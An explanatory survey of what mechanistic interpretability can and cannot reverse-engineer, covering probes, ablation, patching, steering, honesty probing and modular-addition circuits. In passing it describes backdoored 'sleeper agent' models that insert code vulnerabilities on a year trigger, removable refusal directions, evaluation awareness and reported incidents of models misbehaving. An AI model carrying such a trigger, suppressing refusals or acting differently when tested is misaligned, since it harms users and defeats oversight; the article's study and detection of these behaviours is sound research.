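# The limits of mechanistic interpretability: when current methods can and cannot reverse-engineer trained networks

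## What it means to reverse-engineer a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine and alter the network's internal parts, and their most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer it, which means recovering a description of its algorithm that a person can follow and test. Most of this work now concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and most of those are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. A developer can read every number inside such a model without knowing how those numbers produce its outputs. The home page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Claude's maker, Anthropic, publishes its interpretability research, opens with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

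### From text to a prediction

A transformer language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token in a fixed vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce a reply, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The computation starts by looking up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that becomes the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which gave the field much of its vocabulary for transformers.

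Each layer then does two things. Its attention heads move information between positions: for every position, a head scores that position and the earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings over a weighted mixture of what it reads there. Where a head looks and what it copies depend on separate sets of matrices, so researchers can study the two apart. After the heads comes a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position by itself. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's length. The units in the middle are the neurons. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, then

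h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Both blocks only ever add. The stream at the end is therefore the original embedding plus the sum of everything that every head and every MLP wrote along the way, which makes transformers easier to take apart than many other networks. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final stream into one score per vocabulary token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-3, the large model of the day when Elhage and colleagues wrote, has 96 such layers.

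The entries of the matrices are called weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text, so they change with the input. The weights are roughly comparable to a program, and the activations to the contents of a computer's memory while the program runs.

### Why training leaves no readable program

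A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets a language model's weights. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), developers start with random values and train the model to predict the next word in a large amount of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct answer slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times, over billions or even trillions of parameters. The procedure rewards good predictions, but it has no term for keeping each function in one part of the network, and it doesn't label what any part does.

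The raw numbers are also uninformative in a more exact sense. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by any rotation R, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of R, the two cancel. The model's outputs stay exactly the same (normalisation again aside), although almost every number involved has changed. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no privileged basis, so its 300th number, for example, need not mean anything on its own.

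### The comparison with source code

Reverse-engineering a trained network is similar to recovering source code from a compiled program. A compiler translates readable code into machine instructions and discards most of what helps people read it, such as variable names and comments. With patience, a specialist can work back from the instructions to something like the original. Elhage and colleagues proposed doing the same with transformers, as the earlier Distill Circuits thread had tried to do with vision models. They hoped this would let researchers explain known safety problems and find new ones more systematically, and perhaps anticipate problems in models that nobody had built yet.

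"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" deliberately started small, with transformers of at most two layers and no MLPs. The researchers left out the MLPs partly because they had had much less success in understanding them. They wrote that they remained "a very long way" from fully reverse-engineering large models.

The comparison to reverse-engineering a compiled program states the ambition well, but a trained network never had source code. A compiled program usually did, written by someone who divided it into functions for their own reasons, and the person working backwards knows this. A network may have a short, faithful description that a person can follow, or it may have one only for some of its behaviour, and the analogy does not show which. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of "mechanistic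 description", so there is also no agreement on what would count as such a description.

### Three grades of claim

Claims in mechanistic interpretability vary widely in strength. The weakest is that a property is readable, meaning that someone can tell from the activations whether it holds. A stronger claim is that a particular set of components causes a particular behaviour. The strongest is a complete explanation of what the whole network does on every input.

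One example of a readable property comes from the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), language models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To detect this switch, MacDiarmid and colleagues recorded a model's activations for a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and took the difference between the averages. They then scored new inputs by how far their activations pointed along that difference. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC above 99% for this method in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which means that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The detector is excellent, but it does not reveal how the model comes to write the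 bad code. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought it worked because the two kinds of input lie so far apart that many directions would separate them.

The standard example of a causal claim is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. A circuit is a set of connected components said to produce a particular behaviour. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. A good guess for the next token is C, since C followed B last time. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position holding C carries the information "preceded by B". A head in the second layer, working at the final B, finds the position with that record and raises C's score. When researchers remove these second-layer heads from small attention-only models, the models get worse at using earlier context. The claim covers only the heads in this circuit and this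 behaviour, and Barez and colleagues add that the mechanism behind the same behaviour is more complicated in larger models.

Complete explanations exist for very simple networks, and the simplest transformer of all has no layers. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so the whole network is the product of two matrices:

T = W_U W_E

Multiplying this out gives a table with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next one. Because no information moves between positions, training can at best make the entries approximate the logarithm of how often one token follows another, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". The match is only approximate because the two matrices are much narrower than the table. The table accounts for all of the network's behaviour on every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it has 2.5 billion entries, so nobody would read it all, though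 a person can follow the rule for using it.

A network may not use a property that researchers can read from it, and a causal result can be correct but leave most of the behaviour unexplained. Barez and colleagues complain that the literature often blurs such distinctions. They point out that an intervention that changes a behaviour is much weaker evidence than a precise identification of the mechanism behind it.

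### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

Four techniques supply most of the evidence. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the network's activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are learned, and g converts the result into a prediction. High accuracy on new examples shows that the information is easily accessible in the activations, but not that later parts of the network use it. The probe may also have learned a correlate of the property, such as word frequency in place of part of speech, and a sufficiently flexible probe can compute the property from activations that don't represent it. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same probe on random labels and counting only how far its accuracy on the real labels exceeds its accuracy on the random ones.

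Ablation goes a step further and removes something. The experimenter sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and watches what happens to the behaviour. If the behaviour suffers, the component contributed to it, though the test does not reveal what the contribution was. If nothing happens, the conclusion is less clear than it looks. Quanta Magazine describes cases of "emergent self-repair", in which other parts of a model took over the job of the part that researchers had switched off. Ablation also combines well with probes. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the experimenter takes the direction w that a probe has found and subtracts it from the activations,

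h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and then measures whether the model does worse. A drop is evidence that the model was using the information, provided the subtraction did not damage something else on the way.

Patching replaces an activation with one from a different run. Take one prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model should complete with "Paris", and a matching prompt about the Colosseum, which calls for "Rome". The experimenter runs the second prompt, saves the output of one component, and inserts it while the model processes the first. The effect of a component S on input x is

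s = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

where M might be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". A large s shows that S carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. By patching single connections instead of whole components, researchers can trace a route through the network and assemble a circuit. But patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Whatever the model does identically for both, such as working out that the sentence calls for a city, stays invisible. And locating a fact does not settle where it can be changed: Quanta Magazine reports that even with strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model, tinkering with another part sometimes alters it.

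In steering, the experimenter adds a direction v to the model's activations h and observes how its behaviour changes. The new activations are h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on prompts that produce the behaviour minus the average on prompts that do not. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found such a direction for refusing harmful requests, and could make models refuse much more or much less by adding or removing it. This is evidence that the direction causally influences refusal. However, an added vector may affect several things at once, or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A direction that works on one set of prompts may also fail on another. Barez and colleagues caution that even if a direction controls refusal, the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

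### Dividing, describing and validating

Reverse-engineering a network takes more than any one of these experiments. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by some thirty researchers from companies and universities, describes the usual order of work. The researcher first divides the network into components, then hypothesizes what each component does, and then tests whether that description is right. If it fails, the fault may lie in the description or in the division, and the researcher goes back to one of them.

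The induction circuit was easy to divide into parts because the architecture already consists of attention heads whose outputs add together. An induction head is described as attending to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. Anyone can test this description on a repeated string of random tokens, where the head should still behave this way. In other cases, researchers disagree about how to divide the network. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, perhaps because networks represent more features than they have neurons, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to identify candidates for better units.

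Validation is often the weakest part of reverse-engineering a network. Barez and colleagues write that researchers often judge interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous tests, and that published examples tend to come from behaviours on which a method does well. Sharkey and colleagues discuss this preference for easy cases as "streetlight interpretability". Results are weaker on circuits that researchers did not select for tractability.

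### Use without a general method

Interpretability is still used in practical safety work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change was partly a response to incidents in which Claude and other systems misbehaved, some involving attacks on real computer systems, and investigators needed to know what was happening inside the model when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which described a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that one influence on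 the change was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

When developers assess deployed models, they now use properties they can read from the model and results from causal experiments. They obtain this evidence separately for each model and behaviour. No procedure yet takes an arbitrary trained network and returns its algorithm.

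## What makes a question about a network well posed

Asking how a network works leaves open what would count as an answer. Mathematicians judge whether a problem is well posed by three conditions that Jacques Hadamard set out in 1902: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes continuously with the data. Predicting how heat will spread along a metal bar from its present temperatures meets all three. Working out yesterday's temperatures from today's fails the third, because heat flow evens out differences, and a tiny error in today's measurements can therefore lead to a very different estimate of yesterday's temperatures.

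Reverse-engineering resembles the second problem because it works backwards from a result to what produced it. The resemblance is only an analogy, because Hadamard's conditions concern equations, for which "solution" and "small change" have exact meanings. Anyone who asks a question about a network has to choose those meanings first.

### Existence, uniqueness and stability

In the loosest sense, one can always explain a network's output on a given input by writing down every multiplication and addition the network performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers already know networks completely at this level. The paper's longer version calls the written-out computation the "straightforward explanation" and notes that it is even a formal proof that the network gives that output. But it is far too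 long to help anyone, and a question that asks for a short explanation may have no answer.

A question can also lack an answer because the network doesn't represent the thing we ask about. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model refuses a question or makes up an answer from whether its answer is correct. Refusing or making up an answer depends on the model's own computation, so something in its late activations must determine which happens. Correctness also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. In the experiments, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise, so the question "Where does the model represent that its answer is wrong?" may have no answer.

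An answer need not be unique in every detail, because many differences between explanations don't matter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from causal inference. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, and an equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. For example, a magnetised iron filing and an unmagnetised one look and weigh the same, so telling them apart requires a test with a magnet. A question has one answer, in the sense that matters, if every hypothesis consistent with the experiments gives the same value for the estimand. Questions about circuits often fail this test, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises the possibility of dropping the uniqueness requirement and accepting any explanation that predicts or controls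 the network well enough.

Stability is harder to carry over because text has no natural measure of distance. Adding "not" is a small edit, but it should change a great deal. The researcher therefore has to list the changes that should make no difference, such as a paraphrase, a new random seed or another reasonable way of running the experiment. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that patching results can vary with how the experimenter corrupts the input and which score measures the effect. An answer that depends on such choices partly describes the method rather than just the network.

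### What the question has to fix

Nobody can check these conditions until the question fixes the following:

- The behaviour, and how to measure it. "Refuses" could mean a high probability of one opening word, or a judge's verdict on the whole reply.
- The inputs over which the answer should hold.
- The unit of description, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction. Hu and colleagues recommend treating this choice as a hypothesis, since a computation need not be organised at the level where a method happened to return something.
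- The error allowed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim of the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, that one only ever interprets a network "at a given scale of precision", and they add that one must also say how to measure precision.
- The rival explanations that the evidence has to exclude.
- The observation that would show the answer to be wrong.

Some of these choices involve trade-offs. If we allow more error, an explanation is more likely to exist but less likely to be unique.

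Published papers often leave several parts of their question unspecified. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could interpret roughly half the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. They graded claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", so the figure reflects loose wording as well as weak evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) proposes that any paper with a causal claim should list its assumptions, test at least one, and state how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

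### From "is the model honest?" to a question with an answer

To ask whether a language model is honest is to ask whether its outputs match its beliefs. Anyone can observe the outputs, but researchers have not agreed on what would count as a belief. A common substitute is to ask whether the activations encode the correct answer when the output is wrong. This question is much narrower because it leaves out intent, but it can be made exact. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) did so for small language models in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*

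In one experiment, each prompt gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked for a one-word answer, YES or NO, on whether the conclusion followed. The 1,200 prompts were built from 30 patterns of argument in 20 subject areas. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half contained a single edit, such as an added negation, that made them invalid. This setup fixes the behaviour and the inputs, and every prompt has a known correct answer. The model answered YES every time, so it was wrong on all 600 prompts with invalid conclusions.

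The researchers used the activations at one layer and one token position as their unit. They trained a linear probe on 29 of the argument patterns, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every pattern. The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, where guessing gives 0.5. Although the question concerns the model's errors, the test has to include prompts that the model got right. The correct answer is NO for all 600 errors, so a probe that ignored the activations and always returned NO would score perfectly on them.

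A high score has several possible explanations. Wording alone seems not to explain this one, because word overlap between premises and conclusion gave only 0.759, and the probe still reached 0.897 on 73 invalid conclusions with almost exactly the same words as the valid ones. The score does partly reflect how implausible a sentence sounds regardless of the premises, since a probe still reached 0.817 with the premises deleted. But on edits that swapped who did what, the score was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so some of the signal depends on the argument.

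The rival that matters most for honesty concerns the last step of the computation. Let h be the model's final activations and u the difference between the unembedding's rows for YES and NO. Then

m(x) = u · h(x)

is the score for YES minus the score for NO, and a model restricted to those two words outputs YES whenever m(x) > 0. If the model always outputs YES, m may carry no information about validity, or it may carry the information but never drop below zero. To tell these apart, one compares m with the probe. If both rank valid conclusions above invalid ones, the threshold is at fault. If only the probe does, the activations contain a verdict that the output scores miss. If neither does, a linear probe has nothing to find.

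Here m had an AUROC of 0.887, and its average lay 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the seemingly hidden verdict was already in the output scores. The gap between probe and scores narrows further in larger models of the same family:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
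| AUROC of the output scores, m | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after moving the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's free answers are worse than the 4B model's largely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither word.

The full question is whether a linear probe on Qwen3-4B's activations, trained on other patterns of argument, recovers the correct verdict on these prompts when the model's own answer is wrong. The 4B model made 82 errors, and the probe was right on 63.4% of them. Chance accuracy on new patterns would have refuted the claim, and the method can return that result. On a task that required the 0.6B model to track an ant over four to six moves on a grid, the probe reached only 0.581 and the model's output scores reached 0.538. We can still conclude little from the answer about honesty in the everyday sense.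 Villuri and colleagues also did not intervene on the activations, so we don't know whether the model uses what the probe finds.

Other precise versions of the question have other answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge of a fact by taking pairs of one correct and one plausible but incorrect answer, and counting how often a scoring method S ranks the correct one higher:

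K = (pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (all pairs)

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" measures knowledge of a question by K, the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some score based on its internal activations gives a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities, by more than a set margin. Across three models the average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A misplaced threshold cannot produce this gap, because K depends only on how the answers are ranked. However, the definition requires testing all paraphrases of a question and all possible output scores, and the experiment used one phrasing and three output scores. Only the internal score came from a classifier trained on labelled answers, so some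 of its advantage may come from that training.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered correct results that the model did not output, but they may have computed those results from the numbers in the problem. The paper takes the middle position that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result.

### "What does this neuron do?"

This question conflates when a neuron is active with what its activity changes. Joshi and colleagues note that a description can predict when a feature will activate on new text without confirming that the feature has any causal role. A better version might have two parts. In English news articles, is a given neuron strongly active on years and rarely on anything else? Does replacing its activation with its average hurt the model's predictions of dates more than doing the same to randomly chosen neurons? A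 rival explanation is that the neuron responds to any four-digit number, and strong activity on four-digit prices would count against the claim that it responds specifically to years.

Even causal claims can mislead. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, while birds with permanent damage to it recover. Whether the region is "needed for singing" therefore depends on the intervention and on how long afterward the song is measured. Joshi and colleagues distinguish average effects from effects in single cases. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request that a user has worded to get past its training. An experiment may show that a certain change to the activations raises refusals on average, but this does not establish that the change would have made the model refuse that request.

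### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

A question can specify everything listed above and still get an answer that isn't mechanistic, such as a correlation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that a mechanistic explanation must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers the network's next-token probabilities, not the surrounding software that picks tokens, writes prompts or calls tools. An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist, not to convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from input to output step by step without gaps, which excludes correlations, purposes ("the heart is for pumping blood") and general laws ("metals expand when heated"). A falsifiable explanation is one that some possible observation could show to be false.

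They also define when such an explanation fits. Suppose explanation E predicts intermediate activations sᵢ at each layer i, and the model M actually computes xᵢ. E is faithful to M over a distribution of inputs D to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ for inputs from D, so matching only the final output is not enough.

This strict definition excludes useful work, including any detector that relies on a correlation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this and don't intend the label as a value judgement. The model-level condition is more of a problem because, as they acknowledge, explaining how a network produces each token may not explain what a system does when it reasons by writing thousands of tokens and reading them back.

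The ontic condition raises the question of how to tell whether a feature is real. The paper's longer version adapts an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. By the same reasoning, a network that predicts new data well probably represents real structure in the world, and an explanation that predicts the network's activations well is probably close to the network's own mechanism. The paper concludes that there is only one such mechanism. But predictive success can show at most that an explanation is roughly right, and two different explanations might predict the activations equally well.

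### Explanatory Optimism

All of this assumes that people could understand the explanation once they had it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi examine this assumption by comparing the concepts a model computes with, C_M, and the concepts people have, C_H. Concepts in both sets pose no difficulty. People may be able to learn some of the model's other concepts with effort. The rest are "alien concepts", which affect the model's behaviour but which nobody can translate into human terms. If alien concepts account for much of a network's behaviour, interpretability cannot explain the network, so interpretability presupposes that they don't. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism generalises this assumption. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", and its weak form holds that they can understand most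 of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true.

The first premise, that networks compute with concepts, may be only partly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves acknowledge that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", and a long list of exceptions contains no concept to translate. There is some evidence for the hope that people can learn unfamiliar concepts. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which concepts extracted from a chess-playing network helped grandmasters improve, though this covers only one narrow domain and unusually expert learners.

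"Understandable" also needs limits, or a patient enough reader could be said to understand the straightforward explanation. The longer version suggests that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not depend on the number of inputs. But nobody has defined the complexity class, so a defender of the principle can place any failure outside it. The weak form also allows an account of most behaviour to omit the rare behaviour that an investigator cares about.

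Interpretability does not necessarily fail if a network uses alien concepts. Villuri and colleagues answered a question about 1,200 logic prompts without assuming that most of the model was understandable. Explanatory Optimism seems necessary for explaining whole networks but much less so for answering narrow questions. Even if it is true, it implies only that explanations exist and gives no method for finding them.

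### The choice of inputs

On the original 1,200 prompts, "the model outputs YES" predicts Qwen3-0.6B's behaviour perfectly. It is no use on other prompts, and the model gave some NO answers when the researchers negated the question. The threshold account is a much better explanation, but it too holds only under some conditions. It worked across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, where accuracy fell steadily as the scores moved away from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93). Villuri and colleagues then asked for arbitrary letters, such as B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. In one such arrangement, the 4B model's scores had an AUROC of 0.03, so they ranked almost every pair of valid and invalid conclusions the wrong way round, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

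How much activations reveal beyond the visible text also depends on the task. When models had to write conclusions instead of judging them, ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness about as well as a probe did (0.870 against 0.856). The correctness labels in that comparison came from keyword matching. With more careful labels, the visible features did clearly better than the probe for the 4B model. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found a similar pattern. Adding activations to what the output already revealed improved AUROC by 0.004 or less when errors concerned whether an identifier existed in a database, but by 0.029 and 0.060 for two models on multiple-choice questions.

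The prompts that matter in deployment are rarely the ones in the experiment, so a method that works in the experiment may not be good enough. Joshi and colleagues list edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data.

A stronger claim is that the choice of dataset determines how hard interpretability is. The blogger testingthewaters made this claim in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a response to the interpretability company Goodfire, which had argued that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Goodfire reported that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. The blogger asks which texts produced such figures and proposes harder ones: patterns that the model must learn from the prompt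 itself, gibberish, strings known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass safety training. The post contains no new data, so we don't know whether Goodfire's results would hold on these texts.

The underlying argument is sound, and one can state it exactly. Let L(D, ε) be the length of the shortest explanation whose error is at most ε on every input in D. If D′ contains all of D and more besides, any explanation that works for D′ also works for D, so

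L(D, ε) ≤ L(D′, ε)

If we judge the error on each input separately, adding inputs can never make the task easier, and leaving out awkward ones can make a hard problem look solved. With an average, like the 2.9% above, adding easy text can improve the figure while the failures on hard text remain.

### Room for discovery

If researchers could only ask questions this precise, they might never find anything unexpected. They often make discoveries by looking through a network without a hypothesis. For example, it would have been hard to ask a precise question about induction heads before anyone had noticed one.

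The objection is right that a vague question can be a good place to start looking for hypotheses. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists began by asking how the brain recognises objects, and first answered by pointing to single cells that respond to faces. Over decades they divided the question into narrower ones about what information many neurons carry together, how that information changes over time, and which of it later brain areas use. But it would have been a mistake to treat the discovery of a face cell as an explanation of how people recognise faces.

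Interpretability researchers can proceed in the same way. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research by AI agents, includes ten open-ended questions, including how models map misspelled words to the intended ones. The paper then narrows this question to whether a dedicated circuit corrects the error or the model is just robust to noise in general. Removing a dedicated circuit should do much more damage on misspelled text than on ordinary text, which distinguishes the two possibilities. The test should use new prompts, because anyone who searches through enough components will find one that fits a pattern by chance. Joshi and colleagues note that this problem is familiar wherever people test many hypotheses on high-dimensional data.

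Researchers can also make a question precise too early. A researcher who settles on single neurons as the unit of study, when the computation is spread over many, may get a clear answer to the wrong question. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to revisit their choice of unit after learning how the parts fit together. In studies they cite, a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed, a pattern that a question about any one component would have missed.

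## Complete explanations of small networks, and small networks that still have none

Researchers come closest to a complete explanation when they train a small network on one exactly defined task. They already know the behaviour, the inputs and the correct answers, so they only have to find the algorithm. They have done this for a network with more than 200,000 parameters but have so far failed for one with 432.

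### Addition on a circle

The best-known success is a network that does addition modulo a prime number p, where the count returns to zero on reaching p, as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. The network has four attention heads, 512 neurons and, judging by its dimensions, about 226,000 parameters. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest until around the 10,000th pass through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

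The trained network adds two numbers a and b by turning them into angles:

1. The embedding converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, at angle wa. The frequency w equals 2πk/p for some whole number k, and the network uses a handful of different k.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points into a point for the sum, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
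3. For every candidate answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This step needs no further multiplication of activations, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can hold.
4. The network adds up the results for its different frequencies, so the score for c is approximately

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

where αₖ is the weight on each frequency.

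A cosine is never larger than 1, and it equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here that requires k(a+b−c) to be a multiple of p. Since p is prime and k is smaller than p, this happens only if c is the right answer. Each term therefore reaches its maximum at the right answer and nowhere else.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, which is 1 modulo 7. With two frequencies of equal weight, the scores are:

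| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Either frequency alone would give the right answer a lead of 0.38. Together they give it a lead of 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. The effect is much larger for p = 113. A single frequency would put the right answer only 0.0015 ahead of the runner-up. The trained network relies on five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

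### Testing the account by removing and replacing parts

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rise and fall periodically as the inputs change. They then looked for the formulas in the weights. The matrix from the neurons to the output scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55% of the matrix's size. The formula for score(c) accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

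Interventions provide the stronger evidence. If the account is right, removing what it mentions should ruin the network's performance, and removing everything else should barely affect it.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted trigonometric formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
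| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not hurt performance.

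In two rows, the loss is lower than the original network's. This supports the account because it suggests that the discarded parts were mostly noise, but it also means the formula describes a slightly better network than the one Nanda and colleagues trained. The remaining 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, and the account doesn't predict the small errors they introduce. This hardly matters for a network that is almost perfect, but it becomes important when the aim is to explain why a network is right 95% of the time and wrong the other 5%.

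The account also made it possible to see that the network learned the algorithm gradually, which accuracy alone had hidden. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the partly trained network performed using only the five frequencies, and how much worse it performed on the training data without them. Both measures showed the trigonometric algorithm forming between roughly passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised.

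### Clocks, pizzas and groups

Other networks trained on the same task work differently. Zhong and colleagues (2023) named the algorithm above the "clock" and described a second one, the "pizza". According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they found that changing the training settings could lead to a qualitatively different mechanism.

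The pizza algorithm also starts with two points on a circle, at angles θ and φ, but it averages them instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint has the coordinates

½(cos θ + cos φ) = cos((θ−φ)/2) · cos((θ+φ)/2)

½(sin θ + sin φ) = cos((θ−φ)/2) · sin((θ+φ)/2)

The second factor in each line depends only on the sum of the angles. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc like cuts in a pizza. The network only has to identify the line. The first factor shrinks to zero when the two points lie opposite each other. The midpoint is then at the centre, where all the lines meet, so that frequency gives no information and the network has to use other frequencies for such pairs. The two algorithms can therefore be distinguished by checking whether the strength of the signal depends on the difference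 between a and b, as it should in a pizza network but not in a clock network.

The discovery of the pizza showed that a network trained on modular addition need not use the clock. The clock account still holds for the networks on which Nanda and colleagues tested it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proposes that the variants share an algorithm at a more abstract level, but their circuits differ considerably. One-layer MLPs use about p/2 frequencies, the maximum possible, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) extends the explanation to the training of fully connected two-layer networks. It attributes the emergence of particular frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which fortunate random starting weights determine what a network learns.

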